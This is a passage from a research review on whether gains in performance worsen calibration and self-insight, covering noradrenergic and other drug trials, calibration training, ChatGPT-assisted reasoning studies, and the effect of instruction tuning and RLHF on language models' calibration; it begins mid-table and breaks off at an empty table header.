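| M-diff (meta-d' minus d') | Lower | p = 0.04 |
| M-ratio (meta-d' divided by d') | About 22% lower | 95% interval from 45% lower to 7% higher |
| Share of high-confidence answers | No significant change | p = 0.63 |

This fits claim (c). The men judged the patches more accurately on atomoxetine, but their confidence was no better at separating right judgements from wrong ones.

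The study could hardly have detected over-confidence, so this result isn't evidence of it. The researchers had asked the men to use "high" and "low" about equally often, so that they wouldn't answer "low" too often on a hard task. A man who felt surer of everything on atomoxetine would still have tried to call about half his answers low-confidence. "High" and "low" also aren't probabilities, so nobody can subtract accuracy from them to measure over-confidence.

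Atomoxetine raised the men's heart rate, blood pressure and pupil size, but they didn't report feeling more alert. Their expectations are therefore less of a worry than in the student-pilot trial, where all 11 pilots worked out when they had taken modafinil.

### How much insight was lost

The fall in M-diff doesn't show that the men used their evidence less efficiently, because M-diff also falls when d' rises and M-ratio stays constant below 1. Across all sessions, their average d' was 1.46 and their average meta-d' was 0.75, so their M-ratio was about 0.5.

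M-ratio is the better measure, and its interval (−0.59 to 0.07 on the log scale) includes zero, meaning no change. Nuiten and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about efficiency. They suggest repeating the experiment with the difficulty adjusted separately for each drug, so that d' is equal and any difference in meta-d' is easier to interpret.

The lack of change in meta-d' is also weaker evidence than it looks. The gain in d' was only 0.39 standard deviations, and a proportional gain in meta-d' would have been about half as large. If meta-d' varies from session to session at least as much as d' does, a trial of 27 people would miss a gain of that size more than four times in five. The researchers calculated that the results fit "no change" about 3.5 times better than "some change", but the changes they considered were mostly much larger than a proportional gain would have been.

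Even the gain in ability is uncertain. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.05. The researchers used a one-sided test because atomoxetine had already raised d' in their attention task, reported in *Catecholaminergic neuromodulation and selective attention jointly shape perceptual decision-making*. But the same men took part in both experiments, so the second is not an independent replication. In *Catecholamines reduce choice history biases in perceptual decision making*, De Gee, Kloosterman and colleagues (2025) gave the same dose to 19 people and recorded at least 3,520 trials from each. The participants judged which of two patches had the higher contrast. Neither their accuracy (p = 0.11) nor their d' changed significantly, but atomoxetine did weaken their habit of repeating, or in a few cases avoiding, their previous choice.

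### Why d' can rise alone

Nuiten and colleagues saw the same pattern without any drug effect. Because the difficulty stayed fixed, the men's d' rose with practice over the three sessions, but their meta-d' did not change significantly. Pupils widen with arousal, and d' rose with pupil size at the start of a trial up to a point, then fell. Meta-d' showed no such relation.

So the pattern may not be specific to noradrenaline. One family of models predicts it whenever people see the patches better, even if their self-monitoring is unharmed. In these models, sensory noise degrades both the decision and the confidence judgment, and further noise degrades only the confidence judgment. Reducing sensory noise therefore improves the decision more than the confidence judgment.

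A rough calculation from the men's average scores suggests that a 10% fall in sensory noise, with the extra noise unchanged, would raise d' by 11% but meta-d' by only about 3%. M-ratio would therefore fall by about 7%. A study of 27 people would probably report this as better performance with unchanged insight.

Nuiten and colleagues consider their results compatible with this account and with one in which separate processes produce the decision and the confidence. The noise account also predicts higher average confidence. They did not find this on atomoxetine, but they had told participants to split their ratings evenly, which would have hidden it. Confidence did rise with pupil size. The instruction allowed this because participants could be more confident on some trials than on others and still balance their ratings over the session.

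### Propranolol and confidence in mistakes

If extra noradrenaline improves decisions more than insight, blocking it might do the reverse. Propranolol, a beta-blocker prescribed for heart conditions and anxiety, stops noradrenaline from acting on one class of receptor. Hauser, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance*, gave 40 mg of propranolol to 20 people, a placebo to another 20, and amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, to a third group of 20. Everyone watched a cloud of 1,100 moving dots for a quarter of a second, said whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence on a sliding scale. The computer kept adjusting the direction of drift to hold accuracy near 71%.

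AUROC2, the chance that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one, was 1.26 standard deviations higher on propranolol than on placebo (p < 0.001). This was mostly because the propranolol group was less confident than the placebo group when wrong (p = 0.036). The two groups were about equally confident when right.

Insight improved without a detectable decline in task performance. The computer would have made the task easier if the drug had made people worse at it, but the difficulty did not differ significantly between groups. However, with 20 people per group, a difference had to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the trial could have missed a moderate decline. The improvement in insight is also probably smaller than it looks, because small trials reach significance most easily when chance exaggerates an effect.

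The changing difficulty is another concern, because it inflates AUROC2. Difficulty changed in all three groups, so this could explain the result only if it varied more in the propranolol group. Hauser and colleagues adjusted for the average difficulty each person faced, but not for how much it varied.

Propranolol also slows the heart, and the same laboratory had earlier linked confidence to bodily arousal. In their published reply to the journal's reviewers, Hauser and colleagues reported an average pulse of 56 on propranolol and 63 on placebo, and said the difference in insight remained after adjusting for pulse. That makes a slower heart an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out other effects on the body. A beta-blocker that hardly enters the brain would better test for those effects.

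The reviewers also objected to the paper's original title, which said that noradrenaline affects metacognition but dopamine does not. Amisulpride had not changed AUROC2, but 400 mg of a closely related drug occupies only about 28% of the relevant dopamine receptors, so the dose may have been too low. The published title mentions only noradrenaline.

### A trial that leans the other way

Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, tested the same dose of propranolol in Tehran. Of the 35 people who enrolled, 30 completed three double-blind sessions, one on propranolol, one on a placebo and one on L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine. In each session they did 200 trials, choosing the circle with more dots and then rating their confidence from 50 to 100. The computer adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy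 steady.

Average accuracy hardly differed between the drugs and the placebo. A statistical model produced thousands of plausible M-ratio values for each condition. The value for propranolol was below the value for placebo in 81% of cases, which suggests worse insight but falls well short of the usual 95% threshold. The value for L-DOPA was above the value for placebo in 60% of cases, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

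The paper also reports much smaller p-values, but they come from tests that treat the model's output as data. In one test, the researchers drew 30 of the model's values for each condition, compared the conditions, and repeated this 1,000 times. Propranolol differed significantly from placebo in 99.6% of the comparisons. A computer can draw any number of values, so a test like this can make a small difference significant without data from more people.

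Another test compared the model's estimates for each of the 30 people. The model pulls these estimates towards the group average, so they aren't 30 independent results. The test gave p = 0.001 for a fall in M-ratio on propranolol, but also p < 0.001 for a rise on L-DOPA, whose group result was close to 50/50. The paper's abstract describes a decrease in efficiency on propranolol, but its discussion states that the model showed no significant influence.

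The trial is still evidence against a benefit as large as the one in London, because Ershadmanesh and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of that size and their estimate went in the opposite direction. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The participants first spent an average of 78 minutes on another task, so they began judging dots more than two hours after taking their capsules, compared with 80 minutes in the London trial. Propranolol's concentration in the blood peaks one to two hours after a dose, so the drug may have been wearing off. That could explain why the trial found no benefit, but not why it found a loss of insight.

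In the longer task, participants chose between people who grew different vegetables, learned which vegetables sold, and rated their confidence in each choice. Propranolol worsened a score that, like the Brier score, mixes confidence with accuracy (p = 0.02), but a follow-up test narrowly missed significance. L-DOPA did not change that score, but it strengthened the link between participants' confidence in one choice and their use of what they knew about the growers when making the next (p = 0.009). It may therefore have affected how participants used their confidence without making it more accurate.

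The 50-to-100 scale also makes it possible to check for over-confidence, which could not be done in the atomoxetine study. In the dots task, average confidence was 0.8 points lower on propranolol than on placebo (95% interval from 2.3 lower to 0.7 higher) and 0.4 points lower on L-DOPA (from 1.9 lower to 1.2 higher). Since accuracy changed by less than half a point, neither drug can have made people much more over-confident. The L-DOPA result is mild evidence that extra dopamine does not inflate confidence by itself, at least at this dose.

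### Ketamine

Self-knowledge can also get worse when performance does not improve. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that blocks receptors for the brain chemical glutamate, produces a dreamlike state at low doses. In *Effects of ketamine on brain function during metacognition of episodic memory* (Lehmann, Neumann and colleagues, 2021), 53 adults studied a list of words and then tried to recognise them during an infusion of ketamine (24 people) or salt water (29 people). Ketamine lowered meta-d' (p = 0.036) but had no significant effect on d' or M-ratio. The ketamine group was also more over-confident (p = 0.037) on an exploratory measure that compared ratings on a six-point scale with performance.

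Average d' was slightly lower on ketamine, so part of the fall in meta-d' may reflect slightly poorer memory. Salvador, Arnal and colleagues (2022) found that ketamine also made people commit more errors when they made decisions from unreliable sensory evidence. Still, a drug can evidently affect confidence directly. If another drug improves performance and worsens self-knowledge, the improvement need not be what worsened self-knowledge.

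### Signals that might separate performance from insight

Hauser and colleagues offer two explanations of how noradrenaline could harm insight. One is that it amplifies strong signals in the brain and weakens faint ones. Suppose the evidence favours "left" by 60 to 40 on one trial and by 90 to 10 on another. After strong amplification, both might look like 95 to 5. The person would answer "left" both times, but would lose the difference that should make her less sure on the first trial. Propranolol would preserve that difference.

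The direction of the London result fits this account, but the Tehran result does not. None of these experiments measured a loss of detail directly. Nuiten and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and trained a program to read the tilt of the patch from it. The program did equally well whether participants had taken atomoxetine or a placebo, so they found no sign that the drug changed how the brain represented the patch, although scalp recordings can miss local changes. Animal research doesn't yet provide the missing evidence. *Adrenergic Modulation of Cortical Gain and Sensory Processing*, a study of the visual cortex in mice, raises an effect of noradrenaline on confidence only as a possibility.

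The other explanation is that an unexpected event, such as noticing a mistake, triggers a burst of noradrenaline that resets the brain, interrupting what it is doing and clearing the evidence it has accumulated. A person who then had to rate her confidence would have little left to base it on. By weakening the burst, propranolol would help people most after mistakes, which is where the London trial found its effect. However, that trial did not measure any bursts, and each person made only about 30 mistakes in the data that the researchers analysed.

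A reset also can't explain the atomoxetine result. The men gave their answer and their confidence with one button press, so a burst triggered by the answer would have come too late to affect the rating.

The scalp recordings suggest instead that making a decision and judging it depend on partly different signals. A signal over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, grows as evidence accumulates. It was larger before correct answers and before confident ones, and atomoxetine increased it in the last 180 milliseconds before the button press (p = 0.04). That increase is consistent with better decisions on the drug.

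On placebo, a signal over the frontal cortex differed between trials on which the men judged themselves well (confident and right, or unsure and wrong) and trials on which they judged themselves badly. On atomoxetine, that difference reversed (p = 0.02). Nuiten and colleagues take this as a sign of poorer self-evaluation. But if the men's insight had depended mainly on this signal, the reversal should have greatly reduced their meta-d', which did not change significantly. The signal may play only a small part in confidence, or it may reflect something that accompanies self-evaluation.

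Studies that interfere with the frontal cortex provide better evidence that it matters. Nuiten and colleagues cite one experiment in which magnetic pulses to part of the frontal cortex impaired insight but not performance, and another in which pulses to a different part improved insight. These results support some separation between performance and insight, but they don't show that noradrenaline improves one at the expense of the other.

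### Whether any of this applies to modafinil

None of these experiments used modafinil, and the proposed mechanisms don't predict that sleep-deprived volunteers who took it would overrate their overall performance, as Baranski and Pigeau found. Amplification and resets would make confidence less informative about which answers are right, but there is no reason to expect them to make people overrate their performance as a whole. The noise account predicts that confidence will rise with accuracy, but not that it will rise more than accuracy does.

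Amphetamine raises both noradrenaline and dopamine, yet the volunteers who took it in the same trial judged themselves accurately. If extra noradrenaline were enough to cause over-confidence, they should have been over-confident too.

The student pilots are a closer parallel, because they reacted faster on modafinil while their ratings seemed to track their reaction times less well. But the narrower range of their reaction times explains much of this weaker match. They had also been awake all night, and the relation between pupil size and d' suggests that the effect of more arousal depends on how aroused someone already is. A direct test would be to give modafinil and a placebo to both rested and sleep-deprived people, use a two-choice task of fixed difficulty, and ask participants for a probability on every trial instead of asking them to split their ratings evenly between "high" and "low".

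## Practice, feedback and AI assistance in people

Most people get better at things through practice and teaching, and increasingly by using AI, so a trade-off that occurred only with drugs would not be routine. In the atomoxetine study, practice produced the pattern described in claim (c), since d' rose over three sessions and meta-d' did not. Whether practice also makes people over-confident seems to depend on what they learn about their own accuracy while practising.

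### Training people to be calibrated

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people give 200 probability assessments on two-choice general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, an experimenter spent 5 to 10 minutes going through the participant's results with them, including a graph of confidence against accuracy. Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. The training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others.

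These people became better calibrated but not more capable, since seeing a graph of their confidence didn't teach them any history or geography. They changed quickly, which suggests that they learned something simple, such as saying "80%" when they would once have said "95%". That would also explain why the training carried over so poorly, because the right correction depends on how hard the questions are.

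Telling people which answers were right has less predictable effects. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe an experiment in which people first tried five questions that looked easy but weren't. Those who then learned the answers were slightly under-confident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't were over-confident. The researchers who ran the experiment thought that people had been surprised by how badly they did. In another experiment, learning the answers on a vocabulary test made people more over-confident. Stone and Opel presume that these people felt they were doing better than they were.

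### Weather forecasters

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service have included probabilities in public rain forecasts since 1965. A forecaster who says "30%" soon finds out whether it rained, and faces a similar question the next day. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes that forecasters can give reliable, or well-calibrated, probabilities for both rain and temperature.

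Stone and Opel contrast meteorology with medicine and clinical psychology, where students learn the signs of illness but get little training in turning them into probabilities, and where experts are often poorly calibrated.

Weather forecasters show that people can be both highly skilled and well calibrated. Comparing them with doctors is weaker evidence that feedback is the reason, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two jobs, and the jobs also differ in other ways. Forecasters have long records of how often it rains in similar conditions. Doctors may never learn what happened to a patient, but they may also overstate the chance of pneumonia on purpose, because missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

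### A lecture without feedback on confidence

Stone and Opel compared the two kinds of training directly. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Half the slides were hard and half were easy, based on how other students had done on them. One group then heard a 30-minute lecture on art history. A second group got individual feedback on its calibration, with a graph and advice to avoid unjustified extreme probabilities. A third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged another 100 slides.

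| Group | Slides | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Over-confidence before | Over-confidence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lecture | Hard | 57% | 71% | 18 points | 18 points |
| Lecture | Easy | 74% | 81% | 4 points | 11 points |
| Calibration feedback | Hard | 56% | 58% | 19 points | 11 points |
| Calibration feedback | Easy | 73% | 75% | 4 points | −2 points |
| Neither | Hard | 58% | 60% | 19 points | 17 points |
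| Neither | Easy | 75% | 79% | 5 points | 2 points |

On the easy slides, the lecture is a clear case of claim (b), because accuracy rose by 7 points and average confidence by 14. On the hard slides, confidence rose by 15 points, but accuracy rose by about as much, so over-confidence hardly changed.

Even that result is worse than it looks, because the hard-easy effect should have reduced over-confidence as the hard slides became easier. After the lecture, students got 71% of the hard slides right and were over-confident by 18 points. Before it, they had got 74% of the easy slides right and were over-confident by only 4 points, so the lecture left them much more over-confident at roughly the same accuracy.

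Calibration feedback, by contrast, barely changed accuracy but lowered confidence, mainly because students used 0% and 100% less often. They ended up slightly under-confident on the easy slides, which suggests that they learned to give less extreme answers in general. The evidence for the improvement is also weaker than the table implies. Compared with the group that got neither kind of training, the improvement was borderline significant on the hard slides (p = 0.05) and not significant on the easy ones.

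Stone and Opel think the lecture misled students by presenting the features of each period as firm rules, so that they expected to get nearly everything right. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) investigated whether people look for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it. If they do, a lecture gives them more material for defending a wrong answer.

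Teaching without feedback on confidence doesn't always have this effect. Stone and Opel describe a 1977 experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people study handwriting samples to learn to tell European from American handwriting. Trained participants got 71% right, compared with 51% for untrained participants, and were better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the better calibration to the hard-easy effect, not to any new skill at judging confidence. Stone and Opel suggest that people who worked out their own rules from samples expected less of themselves than people who heard a lecture. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it only after seeing the results.

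Practice alone didn't increase over-confidence either. Students who got no training improved by about 4.5 points on the easy slides, and their over-confidence fell slightly, though not significantly.

The evidence only partly supports the rule that gaining skill improves calibration only when it comes with feedback. None of Stone and Opel's groups received both the lecture and the calibration feedback, so their experiment can't show what happens when people gain skill and get feedback together. The lecture group also got some feedback, since it was quizzed on 20 of the earlier slides.

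The experiment doesn't test claim (c). Stone and Opel report that the lecture improved "discrimination", by which they mean how well students' probabilities separated later artworks from earlier ones. That score improves when students get more answers right, even if they are no better at spotting their mistakes.

### Reasoning with ChatGPT

AI assistance can raise performance in minutes, without the user learning anything. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logical-reasoning problems from the law-school admission test, with a ChatGPT window (running GPT-4o) beside each one. Participants had to send at least one prompt per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain" and, at the end, estimated how many of the 20 they had solved.

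Participants who used AI solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without AI averaged 9.5. The gain and the overestimate were therefore both about 3.5 problems, which Fernandes and colleagues round to three and four, respectively.

Testing whether AI caused the overestimate requires knowing how far people overrate themselves without it. The first study had no unaided group of its own, so its AI users could only be compared with the earlier sample, and they were more biased by that comparison. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own unaided group and promised everyone a small bonus for estimating their score accurately.

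| | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First study, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Overconfidence persisted with AI but didn't grow. In the second study, the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from roughly 0.9 problems less overestimation with AI to 0.7 more. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people in the unaided group but only 5 of the 250 in the AI group, mostly for finishing too fast. The people who remained in the unaided group may have been more careful than average.

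People without AI overestimated themselves just as much, but later accounts have missed this comparison. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes the gap between actual and estimated scores as widening with AI. The title of Aalto University's news article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, makes a causal claim.

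Confidence in single answers looks slightly better still. In the second study, it averaged about 85 on the slider with AI, where accuracy was 67%, and 75 without AI, where accuracy was 49%. If the slider is read as a percentage, AI reduced over-confidence from about 27 points to 18. But "unsure" isn't the same as a 0% chance of being right, so these figures are only suggestive. The hard-easy effect also predicts some reduction, because ChatGPT made the problems easier. The overestimate of the whole score stayed the same, which is a little disappointing by that standard. A fairer test would give the unaided group easier problems, so that both groups got about 13 right.

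The results match claim (c) most clearly. AI raised accuracy by 18 points, but users were no better at recognising their remaining mistakes (AUROC2 was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without). AUROC2 normally rises with performance, so the lack of change might conceal a loss of metacognitive efficiency. There is no good way to check this, because the problems had five options and many of the correct answers came from ChatGPT. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on the chatbot, often by pasting in the problem and accepting its answer.

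### Skill and self-assessment with AI

Without AI, the people who scored lowest overestimated themselves most, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Fernandes and colleagues report that it disappeared with AI. They based this on a statistical model in which a person's estimate depends on skill θ, a bias b shared by the group, and a noise term σ:

expected share estimated correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. When σ is 1, everyone's estimate shifts by the same amount on the underlying scale. When σ is above 1, estimates depend less on skill, so weak performers overrate themselves more than strong ones. In the second study, σ was 1.53 without AI. With AI it was 1.13, which was not distinguishable from 1.

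In the raw scores, the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves more than the highest scorers, but the pattern was weaker. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group solved 10.8 problems and claimed 15.3, while the highest-scoring group solved 16 and claimed 17.7. Some of that difference in overestimation is inevitable, because someone who solved 16 of 20 problems can't overestimate by more than four. In the second study, the lowest quarter still overestimated more than the highest quarter when using AI, but the difference, measured in standard deviations, was about half as large as without AI.

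AI also made the scores more alike. In the second study, their standard deviation was 2.4 with AI and 3.6 without, so there were smaller differences in performance for self-assessments to reflect. A person's score with ChatGPT also reflects more than their skill, since it depends heavily on what the chatbot answered and whether the person accepted it. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware" without correcting anyone's poor self-assessment.

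In both studies, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of about 0.2). This knowledge was self-reported, so people who generally overrate themselves may also have overrated their knowledge of AI.

### The aided result and one's own ability

Someone who uses AI can judge how good the result is, or how well she could have done alone. A lawyer deciding whether to send a memo she wrote with ChatGPT needs to know how good the memo is. If she is about to argue the same point in court without ChatGPT, she needs to know how well she can do on her own.

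In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants before and after using ChatGPT how many problems they would solve without it. The guess was 11.6 on average both times. This was probably about two too high, since unaided people in the earlier sample scored 9.5. Koch proposes that people judge themselves by what they produce with AI, so their view of their own ability rises with the output. These participants' estimates didn't rise, at least over a session of about 40 minutes.

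They may have misjudged their aided scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT. After the test, they guessed on average that it would have solved 17.7 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. A few people must have entered impossible numbers, because the guesses are too spread out for a scale that stops at 20. But the average guess was also about 18 in the two score groups where the spread looks normal. Someone who copies most of her answers from a chatbot and thinks it gets 18 right will naturally expect a score near 18, however well she judges her own ability.

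In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict only their unaided performance. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten problems in fraction arithmetic, predicted how many of six similar problems they would solve without help, and then tried them. One group practised without AI. The other four could use an assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request. One of these four had only the assistant. The others also received written feedback on how much they had relied on it, points for relying on it less, or both.

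People underestimated their final scores in all five groups, and the size of the error did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.219). During practice, people who had the AI assistant but no feedback or points got 77% right, compared with 68% for those without it. On the final test, the two groups scored 62% and 65%, a difference well within what chance could produce. The assistant therefore improved scores only during practice, and it didn't lead people to overestimate their own ability.

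This null result has limits. Each group had about 140 people, and there were only six problems to predict. If prediction errors varied between people by about two problems, as the scores did, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about half a problem either way. Many participants also used the assistant sparingly. In the group with the assistant alone, 31% never used it, and on average people asked for the full answer to only 18% of the problems.

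Fernandes and colleagues found overestimation and Maier and colleagues found underestimation partly because they asked participants to judge different things. This can't be the whole explanation, because the groups without AI had only their own work to judge and still erred in opposite directions. The tasks probably matter too. Maier and colleagues showed participants the correct solution after every practice problem, which gave participants ten recent results to go on, whereas the law-school problems used by Fernandes and colleagues offer few clues that an attractive answer is wrong. Within each study, people with and without AI erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

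The written feedback in Maier and colleagues' study improved scores on the final test and made people less likely to request full answers. Unlike calibration training, it described how people had used the assistant rather than how accurate their predictions were, so there was no particular reason to expect it to improve their calibration.

AI can also reduce a person's own ability without the person noticing. Koch, and separately Maier and colleagues, describe a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students. Those who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did 48% better during practice and 17% worse on a later exam without it. They were less able than they would otherwise have been and didn't realise it, so their view of their own ability was less accurate. That is a serious problem for teachers, but it isn't a case where greater ability made calibration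 worse.

More often, researchers measure performance with and without AI but don't ask about confidence. Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, had 30 adults do puzzles and reading tasks over four weeks, half of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group did better on the tasks but gained no more than the other group on standard tests of reasoning and vocabulary. With 15 people per group, only a large difference would have shown up. If the researchers had asked participants how much they had improved, the answers would have been hard to interpret unless the question specified whether it meant with or without ChatGPT.

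Longer use might still change how people see themselves. Koch cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in the accuracy of self-judgement among people who routinely hand work to AI and rarely evaluate themselves. Because the review is about negative effects, it can't show how often people who use AI judge themselves as well as before.

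## Instruction and preference training in language models

Instruction tuning and preference training turn a base language model into an assistant. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that the assistant's token probabilities match its accuracy less well than the base model's did. They disagree about whether the training removes the model's information about its own reliability or only makes its token probabilities stop reflecting that information. It is also unclear whether any gain in capability caused the worse calibration.

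### Early evidence from 2022 and 2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that are now several generations old. Base models, which have not had instruction or preference training, gave probabilities close to their accuracy on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where one token is the whole answer. The models could also judge their own answers to some extent, as measured by the probability they gave to "true" when asked whether an answer was correct. *Know When You're Wrong* notes that this self-evaluation was much better calibrated when the prompt contained more examples.

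The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, March 2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after RLHF. OpenAI grouped the four answer options for each question by the probability the model gave them, then checked how often the options in each group were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after RLHF.

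The second figure looks small partly because it counts all four options. Most studies count only the option that the model chooses. Suppose a model is right on a share a of the questions and always puts 100% on its choice. Counting only its choices, its ECE is 1 − a. Counting all four options, it is half that:

ECE = ¼ × (1 − a) + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2

The formula's first term covers the chosen options, and the second covers the rest, which get a probability of zero although a few of them are right. GPT-4's base model scored 86% on the full MMLU, and at that accuracy the formula gives a calibration error of 0.07. If accuracy on OpenAI's subset was similar, GPT-4 after RLHF was about as miscalibrated as a model that always puts all its probability on its top option.

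After RLHF, GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but its exam results did not improve. This resembles claim (a), in which confidence rises but accuracy does not.

Later that year, Tian and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that assistants' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. This was the first sign that the damage to calibration might depend on how researchers measure confidence.

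Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tried to find out which stage of training harms calibration. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca, a set of instructions generated by an OpenAI model, or a set written by volunteers. They then measured its ECE on predicting ordinary text, recalling facts and answering MMLU questions. Calibration generally got worse, and longer training worsened it further. Alpaca did more harm than the volunteers' data, perhaps because its examples were more alike. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, so here too calibration declined without much gain in capability.

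Adding RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model did not significantly worsen its calibration further, but this is weak evidence that preference training is harmless. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA prevented most of the harm to calibration. The model was also already miscalibrated when RLHF began.

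The same study found no trade-off during the first stage of training. Across eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger ones were more accurate and better calibrated when recalling facts.

### Why text prediction produces calibration

Token probabilities are hard to interpret when a model answers in sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple ask a model the same question 50 times and use a second model to group the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence, and the model counts as correct if that group has the right meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

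Developers don't train base models specifically to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration emerges because a miscalibrated model could easily be adjusted to predict text better. Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Like the Brier score, this loss is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities.

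Take all the questions on which a model gives its favourite meaning a probability p, and suppose that meaning is right on a share a of them. Now multiply the probability of every string with that meaning by e^τ, and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The average loss changes by:

change in loss = log(1 − p + p × e^τ) − a × τ

At τ = 0, the slope of this expression is p − a. A slightly negative τ therefore reduces the loss if the model is over-confident (p > a), and a slightly positive τ reduces it if the model is under-confident (p < a). The best value is τ = 0 only when p equals a. For a model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time, the best τ is about −0.44, which lowers its confidence to 60% and its loss by 0.023 per question.

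Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They can't prove this for real language models, but the assumption is fairly weak because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor of text.

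A difficulty remains because a language model writes one token at a time. To make all the "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before the wording is determined. It can do this easily only if it can already estimate how likely its answer is to be Paris. Such an estimate is plausible for a short factual question but much less so for a problem that takes a page of working, so the theory predicts poor calibration when models reason step by step.

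The researchers tested this condition directly on five base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers to school mathematics problems. Models tended to be better calibrated in the settings where this distribution was easier to predict. The add-on didn't need the right answers, so the test predicts calibration without information about accuracy.

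### What the theory predicts for further training

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, so the theory predicts that the model will stay calibrated on text like its fine-tuning data. RLHF and DPO don't use a proper loss on the model's answers, so the theory doesn't predict calibration after them, though it doesn't rule it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with up to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Many of the models further trained as assistants were poorly calibrated, and most of those were over-confident. Accuracy and calibration error were unrelated among the base models, which is further evidence that capability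 gained from text prediction doesn't harm calibration.

The researchers compared three models from one lineage, which separates the training stages in a way that comparing base models with finished assistants doesn't. The three were the base model Mistral-7B and two versions of Zephyr, an assistant built from it: one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO as well. The DPO version had the worst calibration, as the theory predicts. The comparison covers only one lineage. It also looks only at calibration error, so it doesn't show whether DPO made the model more capable.

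The result can be reconciled with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the harm to calibration comes from supervised fine-tuning if the amount and variety of the data matter as well as the loss. A proper loss rewards true probabilities only on the text that the model trains on, and a model can become too sure of examples it has already seen. Zhu and colleagues made three passes through a small dataset. After the first pass, their model trained on the volunteers' data was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but its calibration then got worse. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a similar problem in image classifiers, which engineers often keep training to improve accuracy after the loss on new data has started to rise.

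Results from models that answer questions about images also suggest that fine-tuning need not harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, but expected calibration error (ECE) went up in some cases and down in others.

### Six newer models before and after

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used token probabilities to compare the base and assistant versions of six open models on MMLU. The assistant versions in the table used a chat template, the hidden markers that divide a conversation into turns.

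| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
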